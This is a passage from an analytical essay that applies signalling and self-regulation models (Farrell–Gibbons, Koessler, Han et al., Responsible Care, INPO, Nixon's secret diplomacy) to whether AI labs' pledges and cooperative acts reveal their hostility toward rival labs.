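The same problem arises with signals that cost more than talk. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a firm that raises money on terms visible to both investors and a second party, such as a competitor. Earlier work focused on separating equilibria, in which the terms reveal whether a firm has good or poor prospects. When a competitor is also watching, Gertner and colleagues find that often all the reasonable equilibria are pooling, meaning that both kinds of firm offer the same terms.

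They show that the reasonable equilibria are those that give the firm the highest gross profit on average, before anyone knows whether its prospects are good or poor. Financing terms mostly decide how firms and investors divide the profit, but the competitor's reaction changes how much there is to divide. For example, suppose good and poor prospects are equally likely. If the competitor can tell them apart, it enters the market only when prospects are good. A firm with good prospects then earns 6 instead of 10, and one with poor prospects earns 4, for an average of 5. If both kinds of firm pool by raising money in the same way, the competitor can't tell them apart and stays out. The average is then 7, so pooling is the reasonable equilibrium.

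Pooling would leave the firms worse off than revealing themselves if an uncertain competitor entered against everyone. If the firms then earned 6 and 1, their average under pooling would be 3.5. So an observer needs to ask what a rival would do with the information before assuming that an expensive act is revealing. If labs would lose by letting competitors learn how close they are to a breakthrough, labs with very different prospects may choose similar funding and public commitments.

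*Capital structure with countervailing incentives* (Spiegel and Spulber, 1997) replaces the competitor with a regulator. A power company wants investors to think its costs are low, so that its shares sell for more, and wants the regulator to think its costs are high, so that it can charge more. Convincing one audience then costs the company money because of how the other reacts. An AI lab raising money may have a similar reason to tell investors that its models are transformative and officials that they are manageable.

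In this model, what observers learn depends on the size of the investment. For medium-sized projects, observers can tell the two kinds of firm apart, because low-cost firms borrow all the money, while high-cost firms sell so many shares that a low-cost firm copying them would have to sell its own too cheaply. For the largest projects, either kind of firm would lose more with one audience than it would gain with the other by revealing its costs, so both choose the same mix of debt and shares. Spiegel and Spulber think this may explain why a 1966 study of American electric utilities found no sizeable link between the companies' financing and their value.

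Foster models a politician whose loyalties are unknown and who can please one of two opposed groups only by offending the other. The politician spends nothing to make a statement that does this, but loses the offended group's support. Foster's main example is from 1992, when Bill Clinton spoke at a conference of Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition and condemned remarks by the recording artist Sister Souljah. This infuriated Jackson, and Jackson's anger reassured leading Democrats.

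The mechanism works only if the two groups have about the same amount to offer. In Foster's model, a fraction *t* of each group's support is useless for any purpose the group opposes. For example, a politician who wins over gun owners can't get them to march for gun control. Honest statements are possible only if the ratio of the groups' strengths lies between 1 − *t* and 1/(1 − *t*). With *t* = ½, neither group can be more than twice as strong as the other. A politician whose true friends offer 1 stays loyal if the other group offers 1.5, because he could use only 0.75 of it. He defects if the other group offers 3, because he could use 1.5 of it.

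A lab might show real sympathy for a rival by taking its side against the lab's own government, but a government usually has far more to give or withhold than a competitor does. If half of what the government gives is useful to any lab, whatever the lab thinks of its rival, then every lab will side with the government, and their declarations will reveal nothing about their sympathies. Foster adds that a private message can't replace a public one here unless sending it harms the lab in some other way, because a private message offends nobody.

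### Claims that come with proof

The cases so far assume that nobody can check what the lab says. *Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) looks at speakers who can certify their statements, as a lab might with an outside auditor's report. Certification rules out mutual discipline, but it makes mutual subversion possible, which cannot happen with cheap talk. In mutual subversion, each listener would learn the full truth if the speaker addressed them privately, but neither learns it when the speaker addresses both in public.

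The two-state model shows how this can happen. Let the lab either prove the truth or stay silent, with *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = −3 for the rival, and *w*₁ = −3 and *w*₂ = 1 for the government. A willing lab wants the rival to know that it is willing, so it shows the rival its proof. If a lab shows the rival nothing, the rival concludes that it is unwilling. The government also learns the truth, because an unwilling lab proves to the government that it is unwilling, and the government takes silence as a sign of willingness. In public, proving the truth would bring either kind of lab 1 − 3 = −2, so both stay silent. (This assumes that a half-convinced rival would already treat the lab as willing, while a half-convinced government would not.)

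Koessler finds that the speaker is always better off communicating publicly in cases like this, because silence protects the speaker. A lab with mixed audiences could therefore have good reason to publish a single report rather than brief each audience privately, and to put very little in that report. Auditors help only if somebody can also make the lab publish the auditors' findings. So it matters what the four outside organisations working with OpenAI may see and whom they may tell.

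### A laboratory test

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students. In each round a computer tossed a coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then reported heads or tails and could lie. Receivers chose between two actions, and everyone's earnings depended on the coin and those actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 in groups of three, with new partners and roles each time. In the groups of three, both receivers got the same message. Each three-person game combined two of the two-person games, so the experimenters could see what adding a second receiver changed.

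| Game | Truthful when alone with receiver A | Truthful when alone with receiver B | Truthful to both at once | Prediction for both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% | 100% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% | 100% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% | 50% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% | 50% |

A prediction of 50% means the message is no better than a coin toss. The senders' behaviour changed as predicted in all ten comparisons between a two-person game and the three-person game built from it. Mutual discipline had the largest effect. Students who had misled single listeners about half the time were almost always honest with two.

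Subversion was weaker than predicted. Senders became less honest, but they still told the truth four times out of five when their messages should, in theory, have been worthless. In the three-person games, 38% of senders were truthful at least four times out of five, whether or not they had a reason to lie.

Receivers did less well, following the theory in eight of ten comparisons. They did worst in the game of one-sided discipline. Receiver B's interests clashed with the sender's, but he should have believed the message because receiver A's presence kept the sender honest. Although 92% of the messages were true, B acted on them only 17% of the time, down from 56% when he was alone with the sender. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that he looked at his own conflict with the sender and ignored receiver A. In the game of subversion, receiver A, whose interests matched the sender's, went from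 acting on 97% of messages to 22%, though most were still true.

A rival lab could make receiver B's mistake. It knows that its competitor would like to deceive it, but may not notice that the competitor would lose too much by deceiving the government. The students improved with practice, mostly in the games that had confused them. But they could see everybody's payoffs on the screen, whereas a lab has to guess what its competitor stands to gain from officials and investors, and has far fewer than 20 rounds to learn.

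### What the models leave out

Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out reputation, so their speaker never faces the same listeners again. In the no-communication case, an unwilling lab gains 3 by lying once. Suppose that listeners later find out, that their distrust then lowers the lab's payoff by 1 in every following year, and that the lab values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. The total loss is *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 3 if *d* is 0.75 or more. A lab this patient would be honest even without a second audience. A lab that expected to win the race within a year or two would still lie, because it would have little future reputation to protect.

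The model also leaves out the way real listeners react to each other. If a government believes a lab's promise and drops its plans for binding rules, the rival can no longer count on those rules to restrain anyone, and it may speed up when the lab had hoped it would slow down. The lab's gain from the rival's belief then depends on what the government believes, so its total gain can't be found by adding a separate gain from each audience. Farrell and Gibbons also point out that a listener who has to worry about how others will respond may prefer to remain uninformed, or at least to seem so. For example, a lab that is known to have heard a competitor's offer to pause will face pressure to answer it.

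The model also doesn't explain what a listener should infer from the speaker's choice of audience, such as when he tells her in private what he could have said in public. Farrell and Gibbons raise this question but leave it for a richer model.

### A government that can punish false claims

A rival may have better reason to believe a promise a lab makes in front of a government than the same promise made in private, if the government can punish the lab for breaking it. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss every public pledge because officials are listening.

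In the earlier case of no communication, an unwilling lab gains 2 from the rival and 1 from the government by claiming that it will hold back. If a law fines any lab that publicly makes this promise and then breaks it, the promise is no longer cheap talk. An unwilling lab will stop making it once the expected fine exceeds its total gain of 3. If the authorities catch half of all violators, the fine has to be more than 6, and if they catch a quarter, more than 12. A willing lab pays no fine and still gains 4 from making the promise, so the promise separates the two kinds of lab. Foster mentions a similar argument from international relations, in which leaders can show an opponent their resolve because their own public would punish them for backing down.

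Without the government's reward for appearing willing, an expected fine of just over 2 would have been enough. A government that praises labs for their promises therefore has to punish false ones more severely. The promise also has to be specific enough that someone can show when a lab has broken it. The voluntary steps in the White House document don't give rivals this kind of assurance. Much the same applies to the 2026 statements about pacing AI development, as long as labs face no penalty for ignoring them.

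Even when a promise is well enforced, the rival learns from it only what the lab will do. A lab with an enmity close to 1 would also keep the promise if it would lose more than it could gain by breaking it, so the promise can reduce the rival's distrust without revealing the lab's enmity.

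## What do governments, customers, staff and investors give labs that cooperate?

In the pledge example, any outside reward above 3 was enough to make a hostile lab sign. Outsiders differ a good deal in what they can offer, and most can hurt a lab as well as help it.

| Audience | What it can give a lab | What it can do to a lab instead |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Lighter or later rules, fewer inspections, contracts | Pass strict laws, investigate, shut it out of public work |
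| Customers | Sales | Boycott it or switch to a competitor |
| Staff and recruits | Their work, public support | Resign, turn down offers, criticise it in public |
| Investors | Capital on good terms | Keep their money or ask more for it |
| Insurers | Cover, lower premiums | Refuse cover |

Much of the research on such rewards concerns pollution. Innes and Sam (2008) list reasons why a company might cut emissions when no law requires it to. It may want to discourage environmental groups from lobbying for stricter standards, avoid a boycott, limit its future liability or attract fewer inspections. None of these motives depends on what the company thinks of its competitors. Their list also includes hurting rivals, since a company that can clean up cheaply may do so to encourage stricter standards that will cost its competitors more.

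### Heading off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can pre-empt regulation. To get a law passed, people have to organise and press their legislators, which takes time and money. They will do this only if the law is worth the trouble, so companies can pre-empt it by restraining themselves just enough that it is no longer worth the trouble.

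For example, suppose a law would make each of two labs spend 10 on safety. The public values each unit of safety spending at 1, and campaigning for the law would cost it 8. If the labs spend nothing voluntarily, the law is worth 20 to the public, so it campaigns and ends up with 20 − 8 = 12. If each lab voluntarily spends 6, the law would add only 4 per lab, or 8 in total. That is no more than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. It still ends up with 12 from the voluntary spending, and each lab spends 4 less than the law would have required.

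The labs don't need to like each other for this to work. Neither can gain by cheating, because if one of them spent only 5, the law would be worth 9 to the public, the campaign would go ahead, and the cheat would have to spend 10. (A lab that cared only about its lead over the other would gain nothing from a saving they both make, but it would lose nothing either.)

The labs do need to coordinate. If one spends nothing, the other would have to spend 12 to prevent the law by itself, which is more than the law would cost it. So a second outcome is also stable, in which neither lab restrains itself and both end up under the law. A joint public pledge is a natural way to move from this outcome to the better one, and two labs with an enmity of 1 would have reason to sign it.

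Maxwell and colleagues adapt their reasoning from the economics of market entry, where an established company usually keeps a newcomer out by making the market unattractive. In their version, the public is the newcomer, and companies keep it out of politics by giving it some of what it wants.

The easier it is to campaign for regulation, the more labs have to spend. If the campaign in the example cost 2 instead of 8, each lab would have to spend 9, and if it cost 20, neither would have to spend anything. Evidence on toxic chemicals fits this pattern. Maxwell and colleagues use membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and find that companies released fewer toxic chemicals when membership grew. Labs that restrain themselves together just as legislators become restless may be responding to the legislators. If so, their restraint should weaken when the threat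 of regulation does.

However, a voluntary agreement doesn't prove there was a serious threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) looks at schemes in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to companies that meet environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. The companies then get the publicity without having headed off anything. We can't tell which kind of agreement the White House document of September 2026 was without knowing what the US government would have done if the labs had refused to sign.

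### Commitments that a lab can decline

A government may also have good reasons to hold back. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, argue that punishing every developer who takes risks can do harm when the risks are small, and that regulators seldom know early on how large those risks are.

In this model, two developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions and moves at speed 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed *s*. A developer who skips them throughout loses everything with probability *p*ᵣ. The precautions cost something and both developers earn a little along the way, but these amounts hardly matter if the prize is big enough.

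The prize is worth 1 per round of a safe race, and *p* = 1 − *p*ᵣ is the chance of avoiding disaster. Two safe developers get ½ each. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast and get *ps*/2 each. If only one is unsafe, that developer gets *ps* and the other gets nothing.

The pair does better with both safe than with both unsafe if ½ > *ps*/2, which means *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. But each developer looks at its own payoff. Against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety gives the higher expected payoff only if ½ + 0 > *ps* + *ps*/2, which means *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*). At *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, developers choose safety unprompted. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they race even though they would be better off if both were safe. Below 0.33, both gain from taking the risk.

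Punishing all unsafe developers helps in the middle range but can suppress worthwhile innovation below it. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both developers agree to it. A developer who then breaks it is slowed down, either by the other developer in retaliation or by an outside institution. A developer who never commits may take risks without punishment.

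In a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well, this produces roughly the right behaviour at every level of risk. When the risk is low, developers who openly take risks dominate. When the risk is intermediate, the most common developers are those who commit, keep their word and punish violators. When the risk is high, most developers are safe without any commitment.

The result depends on several conditions:

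- Someone has to be able to see violations and punish them. When developers do the punishing themselves, it has to hurt the violator much more than the punisher, or developers who commit and then cheat will survive.
- The developers who punish violators are safe only with partners who have also committed. They don't restrain themselves alone.
- The race has to be short, with a final prize much larger than the income along the way.

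Two other features make it risky to apply the model to real labs. Its developers learn by imitation over many races, while the handful of real labs may run only one. The model also assumes that a disaster harms only the developer who caused it. If it also hurt the public, the range in which risk-taking is good for everybody would shrink or disappear.

The model does show that safety commitments need little goodwill between developers. A developer who loses the race gets none of the prize even if the winner was perfectly safe, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Commitments still take hold because the punishment for breaking them makes them worth keeping.

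### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried a commitment without punishment. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's polls showed that people didn't tell chemical companies apart unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so no company could repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government regard as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

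The association required all its members, about 180 companies, to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no third party had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

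In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme made a difference. They used the emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities from about 1,500 companies reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

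Large companies, companies that concentrated on chemicals and companies with well-known names were more likely to belong. (King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.) These companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than others of the same size and branch of the industry were also more likely to belong.

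Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that relies on the few companies that joined late or left early. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed members' emissions reductions, but more confident that it didn't speed them up.

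The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, mostly among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of activists and officials to non-members. They also mention a more charitable explanation for their results, that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

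They compare the programme to a smoke screen because it hid differences in how companies would otherwise have responded to public pressure. Membership also worked as informal insurance, because a company could argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice.

The industry later made changes. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that, in reply to the study, the industry pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. He thinks successful programmes usually have impartial checks and outside pressure, such as activists or the threat of regulation, to discipline members.

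### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies bound themselves much more tightly after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. Rees found in *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the institute, that one of the industry's aims was to avoid stricter rules from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a study for a federal commission, summarises his findings.

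INPO's inspection teams include engineers on loan from other operators. Between 1980 and 2010 the teams did nearly 1,200 evaluations, about one every two years at each plant, and more than 13,000 people from the industry took part. INPO briefs each company's chief executive on the results in front of the company's own managers. Once a year it brings all the chief executives together and discusses every plant's grade, which Rees calls "management by embarrassment". Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes an executive at the power company NRG Energy, who said that the chief executives "are really challenged by their peers".

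INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but several times in its first 15 years it pressured operators into shutting down or delaying a restart. Rees describes how it got the managers of the Peach Bottom plant replaced. According to King and Lenox, the industry twice disclosed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

The public sees little of this, because INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that staff will speak freely. It won the right to keep them confidential in 1993, after nine years of litigation with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Rees had to get his material from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a plant operator that is subject to freedom-of-information law because it is a federal agency. In 1985 a panel of industry leaders recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants. This was the only one of the panel's recommendations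 that the industry rejected.

In 2010, INPO's chief executive told the government commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output in the early 1980s and more than 91% by the 2000s. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from seven a year to none, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level. The commission concluded that INPO was central to the industry's transformation and perhaps the most important part of it.

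INPO's effect is harder to isolate than Responsible Care's, because every nuclear plant operator belongs to INPO, leaving no non-members to compare, and the NRC was regulating the same plants. Inspections also failed to prevent a near disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. But INPO clearly got operators to do things they would not have done otherwise, such as replacing managers, whereas King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care had sped up its members' progress.

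### Why INPO bound its members more tightly

Nuclear operators share a fate, partly by law. An executive quoted in Claims Journal said "we sink or swim together". Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators insure each other by sharing the cost of a large accident at any one plant. Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, calls this arrangement a suicide pact and argues that the industry set up INPO when Three Mile Island made it realise what it had agreed to.

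Chemical companies also shared a fate, but only through their reputation. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish a bay run out of fish, while a chemical company's pollution hurts its competitors only if the public hears of it. A trade association can therefore protect its members by improving the industry's public image without reducing pollution. This is harder in an industry whose members have to pay for one another's accidents.

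A second weakness of Responsible Care was that a chemical company could do nothing and still report steady progress. Peer inspection dealt with this problem in the nuclear industry, where operators have to let in engineers who run similar plants and know where to look for problems. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* also credits INPO's success to its dealings with workers, managers and senior executives, which make it more likely that bad news reaches the top of a company.

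The nuclear industry's mutual insurance company came to require INPO membership and to use INPO's plant ratings when setting premiums, so an operator can get cover by being a member but needs good ratings to get a better price. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written soon after INPO's founding, had already described the link with insurers as the key to making INPO work. Wolak and Taylor, who look for lessons for financial regulators in nuclear power, also emphasise the combination of comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives.

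King and Lenox add that INPO had fewer members to supervise, a regulator in the background that could punish them, and less competition among them, because government regulation limited it. The limited competition makes INPO a doubtful precedent for AI. A utility loses very little when another utility runs its reactor well, so operators probably felt little enmity toward each other from the start. INPO shows that companies with so little at stake in each other's success can inspect each other strictly, but it doesn't show that inspection makes fierce competitors friendlier.

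It is also hard to say what a similar institute for AI would reveal about the labs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the only disaster is the final one, a lab with an enmity of 1 gains nothing by making its rival safer, while a lab with lower enmity does gain. Help with a rival's safety would therefore be good evidence of low enmity in that model, but weaker evidence if smaller accidents can also hurt every lab. Suppose a smaller accident at the rival would bring in rules that cost every lab 100, and peer inspection would make such an accident 5 percentage points less likely. Inspection is then worth 5 to any lab, whatever its enmity.

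This reverses if outsiders blame only the lab that had the accident. Its competitors may then pick up its customers, and a lab with high enmity would rather let the accident happen. So it matters whether outsiders treat the labs as one industry or as separate companies. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission investigated the whole industry, but earlier that year another part of the government had singled out one lab.

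### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after a dispute over the safeguards on the company's technology. Washington usually reserves this label for companies from countries it sees as adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the label bars Pentagon employees and contractors from using Anthropic's products, and that no American company had received it before. Minevich's commentary *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon* (2026) values the contract Anthropic lost at $200 million and adds that the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the company's AI model.

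Anthropic sued on 9 March, claiming that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration. That day, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

The government had punished Anthropic for insisting on safeguards, while some of its competitors' employees had rewarded it. A competitor's management had to consider both groups, because federal agencies were moving their AI work to other providers, but some of its own researchers sympathised with Anthropic and could leave. Such a lab can tell its staff that it shares Anthropic's principles and still bid for the work. Its words of support would therefore be weak evidence of how hostile it is to Anthropic, and turning down the work would be stronger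 evidence.

The brief is better evidence than words of support from management would be, because the signatories were opposing an administration that had just punished a company over a disagreement. But it is evidence only about the signatories, since employees who sign a brief don't commit their employers to anything. Business Today's *OpenAI and Google employees defend Anthropic in lawsuit against U.S government* (2026) quotes them calling the label an "improper and arbitrary use of power that has serious ramifications for our industry". Employees with no particular affection for Anthropic could have signed because the government could do the same to their own companies next.

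The case also shows that government and staff may want opposite things. The public, officials and investors could all welcome a company's membership in Responsible Care, but a lab that keeps its safeguards against a government's wishes may gain recruits and lose contracts, and the losses can exceed the gains. Any estimate of the outside rewards for cooperation therefore has to subtract the penalties.

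### Investors

Investors can reward cooperation without caring about safety. Suppose a lab faces a 10% chance of a law that would cost it $5 billion, and a joint pledge would cut this chance to 5%. The pledge is then worth $250 million to the lab's owners, before counting any customers or recruits it attracts, so even a shareholder who wanted the lab to beat its competitors would want it to sign.

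Some investors care about safety but reward the wrong thing. King and Lenox mention managers of socially responsible funds who favoured companies that had adopted their trade association's standards. Their figures suggest that a manager who looked only at membership of Responsible Care would have been more likely to pick companies that polluted heavily for their size and branch of the industry. The nuclear insurers avoided this problem because they could see the inspection grades. Investors in AI labs could do something similar by making part of their funding depend on what independent evaluators found, rather than on whether a lab gave the evaluators access.

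A lab's statements to investors in a public share offering deserve more trust than a press release, since buyers can sue if the offering documents contain false statements. But a lab could hide its hostility toward competitors without lying. It could truthfully tell shareholders that it works with them on safety because an accident at any one lab might bring costly regulation for all.

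## Which features show that an act is addressed to competitors?

Statements to shareholders show little about how labs regard each other. An observer should look instead for acts meant for the rivals themselves, and then ask what those acts convey, because an act addressed to a rival can be hostile. For example, a lab might send a competitor a letter threatening to sue it for poaching staff.

An act can be defined as addressed to whoever's response makes it worthwhile for the sender. This definition is more usable than one based on whom the sender had in mind. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that nobody can detect a company's intentions, and that a company may not have any particular intention behind a signal. Suppose a lab loses 4 by sharing safety tests, and gains 1 from its rival's response and 6 from outsiders' responses. The lab would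 still come out 2 ahead if the rival couldn't respond, but 3 behind if outsiders couldn't, so the act is addressed to outsiders. If the two gains were swapped, it would be addressed to the rival, and if both were 6, it would be addressed to both.

People outside the lab don't know these numbers, so they must judge by the act's visible features. Scholars of diplomacy have worked on this problem for much longer, and they can sometimes check their answers when archives open.

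### Nixon's private promises

In October 1971 President Nixon sent Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to Taipei to assure Taiwan of American support. Ten days later Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger arrived in Beijing. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2023), Nixon was using Kissinger to secretly assure Chinese leaders that he would abandon Taiwan. When Nixon went to Beijing in February 1972, he privately told Premier Zhou Enlai that Taiwan was part of China and that the United States would not support any movement for Taiwanese independence. Burr's *Nixon's Trip to China* (2003) notes that no president publicly ruled out such support until Bill Clinton in 1998. The Diplomat's *What Did Nixon Promise China About Taiwan* (2022) quotes Nixon telling Zhou that they had to "find language which will meet your need" without rousing Nixon's opponents at home.

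In Farrell and Gibbons's model, Zhou should have ignored this. Nixon wanted Zhou to believe him whether or not he meant what he said, and he was telling Taipei something else. *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) explains why such a promise can still be credible. Leaders reassure an enemy in secret when they face strong opposition at home. The enemy could then publish what they said, and the leaders' own public would punish them. By entering secret talks, they also accept a risk of exposure that they can't control. The paper's two cases are Nixon's assurances and the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the Oslo I Accord in 1993.

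The argument also applies to labs. Suppose a lab privately promises a rival that it will hold back its next model. The rival's slowdown in return would benefit the lab by 3, but if the promise became public, its investors' anger would harm it by 10. If the lab keeps its word, there is still a 10% chance that the promise leaks, so it expects to gain 3 − 1 = 2. If it breaks its word, the rival feels cheated and may publish the promise, which raises the chance of exposure to 50%, so the lab expects 3 − 5 = −2. Only a lab that means to keep the promise will make it. This meets Foster's condition that a private message works only if sending it harms the sender in some way, since the lab risks its investors' anger.

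The rival must also be willing to expose the lab. Zhou, too, wanted better relations with Washington, and exposing Nixon would have damaged them. Nixon also protected himself by insisting that he could not make a "secret deal". The threat of exposure gives a rival no leverage over a lab whose investors wouldn't mind.

On 23 February Kissinger described the Soviet forces along China's border to Marshal Ye Jianying and the deputy foreign minister, including the numbers of divisions and aircraft and the explosive yield of nuclear warheads. He told them that nobody else in the US government except Nixon knew of the briefing, not even the intelligence staff who had prepared the material. Ye called it an "important indication" that the United States wanted to improve relations. Burr reports that such briefings became a regular part of Kissinger's visits, until relations worsened and the Chinese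 turned one down in October 1975.

### Covert acts that an adversary can see

A government can hide an act from the public while its enemy still sees it. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) studied covert Soviet and American interventions in the wars in Angola and Afghanistan. Using declassified records, they found that both the opposing superpower and the local allies noticed the secret supply of weapons and took it as a sign of resolve. The aid was credible because the supplier couldn't get its resources back and its leaders risked escalation by the other side and trouble at home.

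O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, finds Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument persuasive but asks why an adversary wouldn't see a covert act as weakness, since covert operations usually cost less and carry less risk than open ones. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and 6 overt ones, and thinks that in most of the covert cases the stakes were too low for Washington to send troops. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that an adversary who knows a leader can't act openly will compare the covert act with doing nothing. Similarly, a rival approached by a lab in private may think the lab half-hearted for not committing itself in public, unless the rival knows that investors or the law prevent it from doing so.

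O'Rourke also asks how an adversary can tell that a covert act is a signal, since states have many other reasons for secrecy. If the superpowers' covert acts in Angola and Afghanistan were signals, the superpowers were telling each other that they would go on fighting.

### Channel, content and verification

These cases and the models in earlier sections suggest seven features that point to a rival audience. Each can mislead in both directions.

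One feature is a channel that reaches rivals and few others. Outsiders can't reward what they don't see, so if a lab makes a sacrifice that only a competitor can observe, it is most likely trying to influence that competitor. This test wrongly indicates a rival audience when the sender expects the message to get out, as when a chief executive copies forty people on a "private" letter to a competitor.

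It can also miss signals that are sent in public. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2017), in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, describe messages that their intended audience understands correctly but others find obscure. For example, a published paper could contain a remark about a training method that only engineers who had tried it would recognise as a warning. Competition authorities also know that competitors can coordinate by publicly announcing their plans. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* shows that a leader can reveal cooperative intentions just by announcing them, if businesses then make expensive changes because they expect cooperation.

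The second feature is content useful mainly to a rival. The Soviet order of battle mattered a great deal to the Chinese army and would have meant little to an American voter. A detailed description of a flaw that probably affects a competitor's model is likewise useful mainly to that competitor. But technical detail can also be for show, as when a lab adds a long appendix to impress researchers it wants to hire. The test also misses messages to rivals that are useful to others. "We will release our next model in June rather than March" is valuable to a rival, but customers and investors will want to know it too.

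A third feature is that the rival can check what it is told. A competitor's experts have every reason to doubt a lab's claims, so a lab that wants to convince them will let them see test results or count chips. A lab that wants to please the public often doesn't need to. However, regulators and auditors also want evidence, and a rival may be able to check a claim only because the lab documented it for a regulator or auditor. The test also fails for secret reassurance. Zhou couldn't verify what Nixon would do about Taiwan after the 1972 election, so if he believed Nixon, it was for other reasons.

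### What the sender gives up

The fourth feature is a sacrifice that benefits the rival or that the rival could exploit. Such a sacrifice makes little sense unless the lab cares how the rival will respond. Of the seven features, only this one has a developed theory of how it builds trust.

Kydd (2000) shows that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. He applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of his model with these payoffs, given here for two labs that can share their safety findings or hold them back:

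| | Benign lab gets | Hostile lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other shares | 1 | 2 |
| It shares while the other holds back | −1 | −1 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |

Benign and hostile labs lose equally if the other lab takes advantage of them, but only a hostile lab prefers taking advantage to sharing. The first round matters less than the second, so its payoffs are multiplied by *α*. Each lab puts the chance that the other is benign at *t*.

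Now suppose benign labs share in the first round and hostile ones don't, and that in the second round benign labs share only with a lab that shared before. A hostile lab could fake goodwill by sharing in the first round. That would cost it *α*, and it would gain 2 in the second round if the other lab turned out to be benign, so 2*t* on average. Faking doesn't pay if *α* is at least 2*t*. A benign lab also gains 2*t* on average from having shared, but sharing costs it only *α*(1 − 2*t*), because it has less desire to exploit the other. It will share as long as *α* is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). (If *t* is above ½, benign labs trust each other enough to share without any of this.)

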